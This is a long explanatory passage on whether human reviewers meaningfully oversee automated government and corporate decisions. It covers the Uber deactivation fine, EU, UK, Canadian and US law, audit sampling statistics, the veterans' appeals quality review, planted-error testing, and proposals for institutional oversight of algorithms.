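### A fine for having no reviewer

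In August 2026 the Dutch Data Protection Authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for automatically deactivating drivers. The case began with a 2020 complaint on behalf of more than 170 drivers, according to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from CNIL, the French authority that worked on the case. The Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when Uber temporarily deactivated drivers for suspected fraud, and when it temporarily or permanently deactivated them for low customer ratings.

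Uber disputes this and plans to appeal. Sterling reports in *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* that the company says it never automated permanent deactivations and that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief. Uber also considers the fine disproportionate because few drivers were affected, citing 126 drivers deactivated in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That figure excludes suspensions for suspected fraud and covers only one year of a case that spans 2018 to 2022.

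A regulator can prove that nobody reviewed a decision more easily than it can prove that somebody reviewed it badly. If the log shows that an account was closed at 3 a.m., seconds after its rating crossed a threshold, the regulator doesn't need to examine an employee's reasoning. If Uber had paid someone to approve each closure, the authority would have faced the harder question from the 2023 case, whether that person's review was adequate.

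The European Commission has proposed amending Article 22 as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the article would no longer be framed as a prohibition with limited exceptions. Industry supporters welcomed a clarification that a company may automate a decision even if a person could have taken it. In March 2026, EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) reported that a compromise text circulating among the member states appeared to have dropped the change to the article's structure.

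The member states agreed on their negotiating position on the package on 21 October 2026. The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* reports that the European Parliament had not yet adopted its own. The member states and Parliament still have to negotiate a final text, so Article 22 has not changed since the Court decided OQ's case.

### What the AI Act asks of the person overseeing

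The EU's AI Act is meant to make human involvement possible before a decision is taken, whereas Article 22 is applied afterwards to determine whether a person was involved. Article 14 of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, a category that includes many used in hiring, credit, public benefits, migration and the courts. Providers, the Act's term for companies that develop these systems, must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The people assigned to oversight must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name.

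The organisation that uses the system, called the deployer, has separate duties under Article 26.

| Duty | Who bears it | A sign that oversight is nominal |
|---|---|---|
| Design the system so that a person can understand, reject and stop it | Provider | The screen has no way to reject an output |
| Give the deployer instructions for overseeing it | Provider | The instructions don't mention known errors |
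| Assign people with competence, training, authority and support | Deployer | Targets leave a few seconds for each file |
| Keep the system's logs for at least six months | Deployer | Nobody can say how long reviews took |

The EU AI Act doesn't require the reviewer herself to read anything. A deployer could train her well, give her authority to reject outputs, and still see her approve all of them. A regulator would have to argue that this arrangement wasn't effective oversight, or that her workload denied her the support Article 26 requires. The workload argument is stronger, because the deployer set the workload and has records of it.

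Article 14 goes further for remote biometric identification, such as finding a face in a crowd. The deployer generally may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified it, although there are exceptions in policing and border control. A second verification helps only if the second person doesn't know what the first decided. Uber also had two reviewers, but its defence still failed.

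The Act also distinguishes between helping with a decision and making it. A system in one of the listed areas can avoid being classed as high-risk if it does a narrow or preparatory task and doesn't materially influence the decision. This exception never applies if the system profiles people. A provider seeking the exception will naturally describe its product as a modest aid, but after OQ's case, a court may examine what happens to people the product rates poorly.

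Metikoš complained in 2023 that the draft AI Act gave affected people no right to an explanation, but the final version includes one. Under Article 86, a person significantly affected by a decision can ask the deployer to explain the system's role in it. This applies even if a human took the decision, so it would have been more useful to the fourth Uber driver than the right he was denied.

The main duties for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2026, but a separate set of amendments, the AI omnibus, postponed them. InfoCom's *Νέα χρονοδιαγράμματα φέρνει η ΕΕ στην εφαρμογή του AI Act* (2026) gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products as a safety component. The EU adopted the change on 29 June 2026, according to Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting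 rules*. Until the duties apply, a person who suspects that a lender's employee is approving automated recommendations without reviewing them will mostly have to rely on the GDPR.

### Meaningful involvement in Britain

Britain kept the GDPR after leaving the EU but rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. Under the new text, which puts the regulators' earlier guideline into statute, a decision is based solely on automated processing if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in it. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision came from profiling. Ministers can also make regulations that define what counts as meaningful involvement.

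The Act also makes the question matter less. The old rule banned most significant automated decisions unless an exception applied, while the new one generally allows them, with tighter limits on decisions that use sensitive data such as health or ethnicity. An organisation must tell people about the decision and let them make representations, contest it and get a human to intervene. A British lender thus has less reason than a German one to have a person approve decisions for show, because it can usually admit that software decides, provided that someone handles objections.

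In its guidance on AI, the Information Commissioner's Office, the British regulator, expects reviewers to weigh the recommendation, consider other available information and have real power to go against it. If reviewers routinely agree with the software and can't demonstrate that they genuinely assessed its output, their decisions may count as solely automated. The second condition protects careful reviewers who routinely agree because the system is accurate, provided they can show how they assessed its output. Notes made at the time or a log of the documents they opened would help, and without either the organisation has only the reviewers' word as evidence.

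Public bodies are also bound by an older rule: an official to whom Parliament has given a discretion may follow a policy, but she may not "fetter" her discretion by refusing to consider exceptions. In *British Oxygen v Board of Trade* (1971), the House of Lords accepted that a department could apply a general rule to many applications, as long as it stayed willing to listen to anyone with something new to say. An automated score can fetter an official's discretion as effectively as a written rule, and she may not notice because nobody has told her that she must follow it.

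The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, used a tool that sorted visa applications into red, amber and green, partly by nationality, before a caseworker decided them. Campaigners challenged the tool in court, objecting both to its use of nationality and to the colours' influence on caseworkers. The department withdrew the tool in 2020 before the hearing, so no judge decided whether a red rating had fettered a caseworker's discretion.

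The best evidence in such a case would come from applicants who sent in information that the tool couldn't take into account. Suppose 300 people with a red rating each sent a document of this kind, such as a letter from an employer. If officials refused all 300, and also refused every red-rated applicant who sent no such document, it would be hard to believe that they had considered the documents. A 99 percent agreement rate between officials and the tool across all applications would be much weaker evidence, since most people have nothing unusual to add.

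### Canadian visa officers and Chinook

Canadian courts have considered similar software called Chinook, a spreadsheet-based tool that the immigration department uses to process temporary visa applications. It displays details from many applications together and helps officers produce notes explaining refusals. The department says Chinook neither decides applications nor recommends outcomes. Applicants suspect that officers using it go through applications very quickly and pick their reasons for refusal from a menu.

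In *Haghshenas v. Canada* (2023), a man refused a work permit argued that the decision rested on artificial intelligence. Justice Brown of the Federal Court found on the evidence that a visa officer had made the decision. He accepted that software had assembled some of the input, but thought the court should ask only whether the decision was reasonable on the record. He wrote that doing otherwise would "elevate process over substance".

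This has a practical advantage for people challenging a bad refusal. If an officer refuses a student because she has "weak ties" to her home country, but her file shows a husband, two children and a house there, a court can set the refusal aside without finding out who or what chose the words. She therefore doesn't need a log to challenge it, which makes this a quicker remedy than any Uber's drivers had.

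But the test protects only people who are given visibly poor written reasons. If generative AI drafted well-written reasons that mentioned the husband and the house, the court would probably uphold a refusal that nobody had considered. Immigration lawyers have also complained that the department doesn't keep the spreadsheets its officers work from, which could provide evidence of this. If it kept them with their timestamps, a court could see how many people an officer refused in an hour, much as the Utah logs show how long each judge had a warrant open.

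Canada sets rules about process in a 2019 government directive on automated decision-making. The directive sorts federal systems into four levels by their likely impact and requires a human to make the final decision at the top two. It covers systems that assist officials as well as those that replace them, so a department can't avoid it by having an official sign each decision.

### Sentencing scores and American agencies

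The best-known American case is *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis pleaded guilty to two charges after police in Wisconsin linked his car to a drive-by shooting. COMPAS, a commercial risk tool, rated him a high risk, and the judge mentioned the rating when sentencing him to six years in prison. Loomis argued that the use of the tool denied him due process, the constitutional right to fair procedure, because the company kept its method secret and the tool described groups of offenders rather than him.

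The Wisconsin Supreme Court upheld the sentence. It ruled that a judge may consider a COMPAS score but may not use it to decide whether to send someone to prison or for how long, and must give other reasons for the sentence. Reports containing a score must also carry written warnings about its limits. The court concluded that the score hadn't been decisive, partly because the trial judge later said he would have imposed the same sentence without it.

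The judge's assurance is weak proof. He may well have been right about himself, but people are often wrong about what influenced them, and a judge whose sentence is under challenge has a reason to believe that he reasoned independently. The Supreme Court refused to rely on an official's assurance in the first *Morgan* case, but a similar one helped decide *Loomis*. The warnings don't help much either, since a judge can read all five and still give the score as much weight as before. Comparing many cases would give better evidence. If defendants with similar records and crimes get longer sentences when their scores are high, judges are using the scores, whatever reasons they write down.

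For federal agencies, the main legal check is the rule that courts must set aside "arbitrary and capricious" action. Under *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983), an agency has to examine the relevant data and connect the facts to its choice. An agency that adopts a model's output without looking at it arguably fails the first requirement, because nobody there has examined the data. The humanities grants that staff cancelled based on ChatGPT's labels are a strong example, since an entry that reads "#DEI" contains no facts that staff could connect to the decision to cancel.

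The argument gets harder to make as the model's drafts improve. If the model writes three careful paragraphs that match the record, the agency can defend them as its own reasons once an official has signed, and the later *Morgan* cases make it hard for a challenger to prove that the official never examined them. The challenger might argue instead that the agency never tested the model. This argument is more promising because an agency that relies on a statistical model normally has to be able to defend the model's assumptions, and the agency's files can establish whether anyone tested it without proof of what one official was thinking.

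Under an April 2025 memorandum from the White House budget office, AI is "high-impact" when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a significant effect on someone's rights or safety. Federal agencies using such systems must test them in advance, monitor them, train the people who oversee them and offer a way to appeal. A system can be high-impact whether or not a human oversees the decision, so adding a nominal reviewer doesn't exempt an agency from these requirements. But the memorandum is an instruction to agencies, and a benefits claimant generally can't sue to enforce it.

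Private employers have had more freedom. In October 2025, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a California bill that would have barred employers from relying solely on software to discipline or fire workers. If an employer relied mainly on software, the bill would have required a human reviewer to gather and consider other information too. In September 2026, California adopted a law against firing decisions taken by AI alone. Any rule of this kind raises the question Uber faced in Amsterdam, of how much a manager must do before the decision stops being the software's. The vetoed bill's requirement to gather other information is useful here because a court can check whether a manager collected a colleague's statement or a sales record, but not whether she thought hard about a number on a screen.

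### Whether the signature is worth requiring

Ben Green, an American scholar of technology policy, argued in 2022 that rules like these can make matters worse. He examined 41 policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people mostly can't do what the policies expect, so the requirement makes a flawed tool look safe and shifts the blame to whoever signs off on its output. He proposed that institutions justify using the tool in the first place.

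The usual reply is that a signature gives the claimant somebody to challenge. The claimant can write to a named official, complain about them or take their decision to court, but can't do any of this with a program.

This reply is weaker than it looks, because a finding of meaningful human involvement under Article 22 can remove the claimant's right to learn how the software worked, as happened to the fourth Uber driver. A claimant can also challenge an automated decision without blaming an individual if the law holds the agency responsible for it. The three other Uber drivers won without having a particular person to blame.

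The reply is more convincing when the named person must do something that leaves evidence. She may have to interview the driver, collect a second document, or record why the applicant's letter didn't change her mind. Someone contesting the decision then knows who made it and can also challenge how she made it. Green's criticism fits rules that require only "a human decision" well, because they encourage an organisation to spend as little as possible on that decision.

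Who gets the human's time also matters. Suppose an office has 1,000 minutes for 1,000 decisions, and 100 of its software's recommendations are wrong. If an official spends one minute signing each decision and performs like the hurried reviewer in the earlier worked example, about 95 decisions will still be wrong. The office could instead let the software decide and have the official spend 20 minutes on each of 50 people who object. If half of them are among the 100 whose cases the software got wrong, and the official performs like the careful reviewer, 88 decisions will be wrong.

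But if the 50 who object are no more likely than anyone else to have a good case, about 98 decisions will be wrong, slightly more than with the quick signatures. People who can't read the letter, or don't know that software decided their claim, may never object. A right to human intervention works best for people who know they have it, while a reviewer who examines each file also protects people who don't object.

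## Ways to make review count, and alternatives to it

A reviewer protects people who never object only if she really examines their files. In the abstract that Notice & Comment reprinted, Samaha compares ways to get officials to do this. He thinks the most effective ones, such as "thoughtfulness audits and live explanations", tend to take the most resources. Measures that take fewer resources, such as personal sign-offs and waiting periods, do less. He therefore recommends targeting the effort instead of requiring every official to reconsider.

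### Signatures, delays and questions

A personal sign-off requires a named official to vouch for a decision, in the hope that she will read it first. Signing takes a few seconds, but she can do it without reading. In the early 1980s, Congress made military aid to El Salvador depend on President Reagan certifying that the country was making progress on human rights. He certified this despite extensive evidence of abuses, and a federal court declined to examine whether he was right, according to *Certification as Sabotage*, a 2018 comment in the Yale Law Journal.

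The comment's main example is a signature requirement that had a much larger effect. From January 2011, the Secretary of Defense had to certify personally that any country receiving a detainee from Guantánamo Bay had taken the steps needed to keep him from terrorism. Leon Panetta, one of the secretaries, said the provision "required that I sign my life away." Eighty-nine men were on the list recommended for transfer when the requirement took effect, and the government approved none of them for nearly three years.

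Reagan wanted the aid to continue and risked little by signing, whereas a Defense Secretary would have been blamed if a man he had released joined an attack. The requirement changed what the secretaries did, but it didn't necessarily make them study each man's file more closely, since refusing everyone takes no more thought than approving everyone. A benefits official who signs thousands of decisions and expects no questions about them is in a position more like Reagan's.

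A waiting period stops an official from approving a file the moment it arrives. This may help someone who would otherwise act in anger, but an overworked official can leave the file unopened for a week and then sign it in ten seconds, so the applicant waits longer without getting a better review. The delay is more useful if other people can use it to respond to the draft decision. The market agencies in the *Morgan* litigation never saw the draft findings before Henry Wallace signed them, and a week's wait would have helped them if they had also received a copy.

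Live explanations are harder to fake than written ones. A supervisor could pick a decision that an official signed that day and ask her, without letting her consult the draft, what evidence pointed the other way and why it didn't persuade her. An official who hasn't opened the file will struggle to answer. Such questions are more valuable when software drafts the reasons. Pasquale worries that referees will approve a machine's plausible rationales to increase their measured productivity.

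If each interview takes two people 20 minutes, 200 a month would use about 133 hours of staff time. Questioning can reveal a lot, as when the agencies learned from Wallace's testimony that he had only dipped into a 10,000-page record. But an articulate official can give convincing answers about a file she only skimmed, and if she knows in advance which file she will be asked about, she can read that one. A supervisor could also use the questions to press for particular outcomes, which is partly why American courts protect officials from such questioning.

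### Deciding a sample of cases again

An audit can be thorough because it covers few cases. Cuellar (2006), in *Auditing Executive Discretion*, points out that courts usually apply one standard of review to every case of a given kind. If judges scrutinized one order freezing a charity's assets more strictly, they would have to do the same for all such orders, so they hold back. An auditor who draws a random sample can examine each order closely without creating that burden. Insurance companies already check closed files this way. Cuellar wanted government audits to publish their results, and complained that federal audit offices almost never examined discretionary decisions like this.

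The most informative kind of audit is to decide a sample of cases again from scratch. Someone outside the reviewing team draws files at random and removes both the recommendation and the outcome, and an experienced adjudicator then decides each case. If she saw the recommendation, she could accept it for the same bad reasons the original reviewer did. Working without it also makes the audit slow. If a Nevada unemployment ruling takes three hours to write without software, redoing 200 of them would take 600 hours, or about a month of full-time work for nearly four referees.

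A disagreement between two adjudicators doesn't show which one was wrong. *Quality Assurance Systems in Agency Adjudication* (Ho, Marcus and Ray, 2021) mentions two judges in the same Social Security hearing office who granted 89 percent and 19 percent of disability claims. If either had re-decided the other's cases, they would have disagreed on at least 70 percent of them. A third adjudicator should therefore settle disagreements without knowing which decision was the original.

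An audit that decides cases again also measures only accuracy, so an official who signs excellent drafts without reading them would pass. That may be fine for a parking appeal, where the driver mostly wants the right answer, but not where the law requires the official to consider the case personally. To check whether she did, an auditor needs a log of the documents she opened or a live explanation of her decision.

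Managers can make audit results look better by keeping difficult files out of the sample or giving them to a lenient colleague. They can also use audits to push decisions in one direction. In the early 1980s, the Social Security Administration at first aimed its "Bellmon Review" at judges who were especially inclined to grant benefits. Litigation and political anger eventually ended the review. Drawing cases at random from every judge makes this pressure harder to apply.

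### What ten mistakes in 200 can tell an agency

Suppose an agency makes 10,000 benefit decisions a month and picks 200 of them at random for a second adjudicator to decide again. After a third adjudicator settles the disagreements, 10 of the original decisions turn out to be wrong. The estimated error rate is 10/200, or 5 percent, which suggests about 500 wrong decisions that month.

A different 200 files would have given a somewhat different answer. The usual 95 percent interval is

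0.05 ± 1.96 × √(0.05 × 0.95 / 200)

or roughly 2 to 8 percent. The agency probably made between 200 and 800 wrong decisions. It shouldn't congratulate anyone if the next month's sample contains only six mistakes, because a drop from ten to six could easily be chance. After six months at the same rate, it would have 60 mistakes in 1,200 files and a much narrower interval of about 4 to 6 percent.

The agency should correct the ten decisions straight away and look for what the mistakes have in common, because these ten claimants are a small part of the problem. Suppose seven of the ten mistakes involve self-employed claimants, who filed 16 of the sampled claims. If self-employed people make 800 claims a month, about 350 of those decisions may be wrong. Reopening all 800 would probably correct most of the month's mistakes, and the agency could stop using the software for these claims until it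 finds the cause.

The audit can also show whether the reviewers are helping, if the agency has kept the software's recommendations. The 200 files might divide like this:

| Software's recommendation | Files | Final decision right | Final decision wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 186 | 184 | 2 |
| Wrong | 14 | 6 | 8 |

Without the reviewers, 14 decisions would have been wrong instead of 10. At that rate, they prevent a net total of about 200 wrong decisions over the month. If review costs $25 a file, the agency spends $250,000, or $1,250 for each mistake avoided. It can compare that with the harm a mistake does, as in the earlier formula for the value of review. Because the numbers are so small, it should pool several months of results before relying on them.

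A sample of 200 will often miss rare faults. If a fault makes one decision in a thousand wrong, it harms about ten people every month, but there is an 82 percent chance that none of them will appear in the sample. Ho, Marcus and Ray describe a partial remedy called stratified sampling, in which an agency draws extra files from categories where it suspects trouble. The agency needs to weight the results, or the extra files will distort the overall error rate. It also has to keep drawing some files from the other categories, since it may suspect the wrong ones.

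### The Board of Veterans' Appeals

The Board of Veterans' Appeals hears appeals from American veterans about decisions on their disability or other benefits. For nearly 15 years, a team of full-time attorneys checked a random 5 to 10 percent of its judges' draft decisions. If they found a legal error, they wrote to the judge, who could correct the draft before issuing it. The Board did this to measure its accuracy and to lose fewer cases on appeal.

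Because the Board randomly chose which drafts to check, the checked and unchecked cases should have differed only in the checking. Ho, Handan-Nader and colleagues compared the two groups in *Quality review of mass adjudication* (2019), using records of nearly 600,000 cases. The checks had no appreciable effect on how often veterans appealed or how often the appeals court reversed the Board.

The Board meanwhile reported that 91 to 95 percent of its decisions were accurate. But when its attorneys had found no errors in a decision and the veteran appealed, the court sent it back nearly three-quarters of the time, according to *New research finds flaws in veterans' claims system*, an article from the Stanford Institute for Economic Policy Research.

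Veterans presumably appealed the decisions they had the best chance of overturning, so the figure doesn't mean that three-quarters of the Board's decisions were wrong. The random comparison is better evidence, but it would miss any benefit shared equally by checked and unchecked cases, as would happen if judges took more care over every draft because any of them might be checked. But the court was sending back most of the decisions it saw, so there is little reason to think that benefit was large.

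Ho and colleagues blame the accuracy score. An attorney who found more mistakes would have helped veterans but made the Board look worse, and the review team counted errors very leniently. An accuracy rate of 94 percent meant that the team objected to only about 6 percent of the drafts it read. Even if judges had corrected every one of those, they couldn't have changed the results on appeal much, because the court was sending back three-quarters of the rest.

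Ames, Handan-Nader and colleagues conclude in *Due Process and Mass Adjudication* that the Board used the programme to satisfy Congress with an appearance of accuracy. David Ames had run the review office. The Board decided 62 percent more cases in 2018 than in 2017 and still reported 94 percent accuracy, according to SIEPR's *When the VA misrepresents performance, veterans suffer*.

Some of the same problems remained years later. In November 2023, Elizabeth Curda of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, testified that the attorneys looked only for errors that the Board considered "undebatable" (Curda, 2023, *VA Disability Benefits*). In one year, they found at least one such error in 144 of the 1,779 drafts they sampled from the newer of the Board's two appeals systems. They told the judges, who were free to ignore them, and nobody tracked whether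 the judges made the corrections before veterans received the decisions. The Board had also lost the original error data for two of the four years that Curda's office examined.

The appeals court was by then sending back about 80 percent of the decisions it received, usually because the Board hadn't explained its findings well enough. Board officials replied that the court has broad freedom to demand better explanations and rarely reverses the result. A poorly explained decision can indeed be correct, but the veteran still has to wait for another one.

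An agency can avoid the Board's mistake by checking its audit against a measure it doesn't control, such as how its decisions fare in court. If the decisions its auditors approve fare no better there than the ones they never saw, Ho, Marcus and Ray advise the agency to reconsider the auditors' standard. The agency should also avoid judging auditors by a score that falls when they do their job well.

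### Planted errors

Airport security uses a cheaper way to find out whether reviewers are paying attention. Some X-ray machines insert the image of a weapon into the picture of a real bag, and the screener learns afterwards that it was a test. An office could do the same with drafted decisions by copying an old case, changing a fact so that the draft becomes wrong, and putting the case in the reviewer's queue under an invented name. A court could similarly test its judges with defective warrant applications.

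Planting errors takes much less work than auditing real ones. If 5 percent of recommendations are wrong, an auditor has to re-decide roughly 1,000 files to find 50 errors and see how many the reviewers caught. The office can plant 50 errors in an afternoon. If the reviewers catch half of them, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 36 and 64 percent.

Planted errors may also make reviewers more alert. In a laboratory experiment that Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues published in 2005, people searched cluttered images for particular objects. They missed 7 percent of the objects when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when one image in a hundred did. A reviewer who expects a few tests each week also has more reason to keep looking. In the earlier example based on Bastani and Cachon's research, the reviewer needed a reward of more than $1,000 per mistake caught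 when one draft in a hundred was wrong. If the office replaced four good drafts in every hundred with planted mistakes, a reward of about $200 would be enough.

Reviewers will try to recognise the tests and may warn each other about them. An invented claimant with no earlier correspondence would be easy to spot. Managers may prefer obvious mistakes because they produce a flattering catch rate. The office should therefore plant mistakes that its software has actually made, and have somebody outside the team choose them. It also needs to include some correct drafts that look suspicious, because a reviewer who rejected everything would catch every planted mistake but do a lot of harm to claimants whose drafts were correct.

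### Changing how reviewers work

Some offices could get better review by having the reviewer record her own answer before she sees the software's recommendation and makes the final decision. The office learns what she would have done alone, and how often the recommendation changed her mind for better or worse. But she has to do nearly all the work of deciding, so the software saves her little time. She can also defeat the procedure by typing "deny" in every case and waiting for the recommendation.

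In the dermatology experiment with CORA, every doctor answered before seeing the automated recommendation, so the experiment can't show how much difference the order made.

Asking for an early judgment makes more sense on points where the reviewer has information the software lacks. Nevada's referees, for example, hear the witnesses. A referee could spend two minutes after each hearing noting whom she believed and why, and only then open the draft. If the draft relies on a witness she found unconvincing, she and anyone who later checks her work could see the conflict. She could still use the software to find the relevant law.

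Offices can also make it equally easy to agree and disagree, which neither Utah's warrant system nor Nevada's plan did. They could require a short reason for either choice. At two minutes a file, this would take an agency with 10,000 decisions a month about 333 hours, and reviewers could fill the space with stock phrases or let a chatbot write them. It would be harder to fake an answer if reviewers had to cite the page with the strongest evidence against the decision, though software will probably be able to supply that too eventually.

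It may be better to make disagreeing with a recommendation less work than to make approving it more work. A reviewer could send a draft back with one click and a few words, and someone else would rewrite it. Her productivity figures would count the returned draft as a finished case. Some reviewers might then return difficult files just to get rid of them, so the office would have to check a sample of the returns.

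These measures won't help much if the reviewer has only three minutes per case. In 2008, 65 percent of American asylum officers told the Government Accountability Office that they didn't have enough time to decide cases thoroughly, as Ho, Marcus and Ray report. The obvious remedy is to limit the number of cases. In 2013 the Social Security Administration capped its judges at 960 decisions a year, about four every working day. The cap probably restrained only the fastest judges, since five years later about 1,500 judges made an average of 500 decisions each.

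A caseload cap gives an official time to read each case but doesn't ensure that she does. An office can also weaken a cap by giving more of each case to support staff, so that the judge signs the same number of decisions but does less of the work. Unless the office hires more people, the cases it doesn't decide carry over to the next year. Veterans were waiting seven years on average to resolve a disputed claim, according to SIEPR. In one quarter of 2016, an estimated 7 percent of the cases recorded as resolved had ended because the veteran died. If slower review would prevent few mistakes, it could harm these claimants more than a quick decision would.

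### Sending people only some of the cases

An office that can't hire more reviewers can give them fewer files by having the software refer only the cases where its confidence is low. The rest would go through without individual review. This is similar to a supervisor studying ten unusual drafts and signing ninety routine ones, except that the software selects the cases for study.

Uncertainty alone is a poor test of which cases a person should review, because a small chance of a serious mistake can matter more than a large chance of a minor one. A case with a 20 percent chance of a $2,000 mistake has an expected loss of $400. One with a 2 percent chance of a $40,000 mistake has an expected loss of $800, and should usually go to a person first. An office can make some of these choices by rule. For example, it might send a person every case in which somebody could lose their home, even if the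 software's estimated chance of error is low.

Errors are harder to catch when the software is confident in them. If it has learned the wrong rule for self-employed claimants, it may misjudge all of them without flagging any. An office needs to look for signs of trouble that don't depend on the software's confidence, such as missing documents or a claimant who disputes the facts. A lack of support in the cited sources may be another sign. In the dermatology experiment, CORA was wrong much more often when most doctors saw no support for its answer in those sources. Such answers would be good candidates for closer review, but someone has to read the sources to find them.

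Managers will be tempted to raise the threshold for human review when work piles up. If people see 5 percent of cases instead of 20 percent, the backlog disappears and the reviewers look more productive, but the additional mistakes are in files that nobody opens. The office should therefore draw much of its random audit from the cases the software handled alone, and require someone other than the person responsible for the backlog to approve any change in the threshold.

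### Letting the software decide, with a quick appeal

If the law allows it, an agency could let software decide routine cases instead of having a person nominally approve them. The decision letter would say that software made the decision, and anyone who objected could have a person decide the case afresh. Walters questions in Jotwell whether rubber stamps are worth the extra step, and the money saved by removing them could pay for better appeals.

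The appeal has to be good enough to replace the review. A claimant shouldn't have to work out what the software did wrong before asking for a person. The adjudicator should decide without seeing the software's answer, and within days if the claimant needs the money for rent. For some benefits, the agency could continue payments until the decision. This would cost money when the software was right, and some people would appeal just to keep the payments coming.

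Many people with a good case will never appeal. Cigna expected 5 percent of the people it refused to appeal. At that rate, if the software wrongly refuses 500 people, even a perfect appeal system corrects only 25 of the mistakes. An agency can also keep the number of appeals low by hiding the right to appeal on page four of the letter, and then cite the low number as proof that people are satisfied.

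The veterans' study gives a reason to distrust that proof. Ho, Marcus and Ray report that it found mistakes about as often in decisions nobody appealed as in all decisions. They also note that the Social Security Administration had learned by the early 2000s that sending cases back to its judges did little to change their behaviour, and that the reasons for sending cases back stayed largely the same. An appeal helps the person who brings it, but to help everyone else, the agency has to audit the decisions nobody challenged and correct the software when it finds a pattern of mistakes.

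Open delegation suits red-light tickets much better than deportations, since a deported person may be in another country, and possibly in danger, before anyone reads the appeal.

### Testing the human check before adoption

All the measures so far assume that an agency will use the software. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms*, Green (2022) proposes "institutional oversight", which would make the agency justify that choice first. The agency would have to explain in writing why an algorithm is appropriate for the decision at all. If the algorithm violates fundamental rights or isn't trustworthy, Green thinks the agency shouldn't use it, even with human oversight. Otherwise, the agency would also need evidence that the people checking the algorithm can do what the agency expects of them, and that the algorithm improves their decisions. It would publish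 its explanation and evidence, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

Green's proposal would change what agencies test. Nevada ran old appeals through its software to see whether the drafts were accurate. Under the proposal, it would also have to give referees a set of drafts, some containing mistakes, and measure how often they corrected a bad draft or spoiled a good one. The Los Angeles experiment on debt cases came close to such a test, but the court would still need to repeat it with its own attorneys working at their normal speed before relying on the assistant.

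Speed is the easiest thing for an agency to manipulate, since it could give reviewers half an hour per file during the test and five minutes after launch. Approval should therefore cover a specified workload and software version, and the agency should repeat the test when either changes. Such tests are expensive for a small agency, but several agencies that buy the same product could share one.

It isn't obvious what counts as passing. CORA improved the doctors' decisions, but even with its help they made more mistakes than CORA did alone, so they weren't much of a safeguard against its errors. An agency with those results could reasonably justify using the tool, but not telling the public that doctors will catch its mistakes.

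Green's proposal also risks holding new software to a higher standard than the people it would assist. The Los Angeles court had granted all six defective requests in the researchers' sample, and nobody had to prove that its existing review worked. If an agency must spend two years gathering evidence before it can adopt a helpful tool, claimants will keep facing the old mistakes in the meantime. A fairer test would compare the software and its reviewers with the office as it runs today.

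Sometimes that comparison will favour not using the tool. If its recommendations are often wrong and reviewers can't tell which ones, human review won't fix the problem. Without the tool, people have to do the work, with their own delays and inconsistencies, and the agency may need to hire more of them. The agency can still use software for narrower jobs, such as finding a regulation or checking that a form is complete.

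Agencies often reach this decision late. Poland's job centres used their profiling program for about five years before the government withdrew it. A few weeks of testing on old cases beforehand could have shown whether clerks could tell a wrong profile from a right one.
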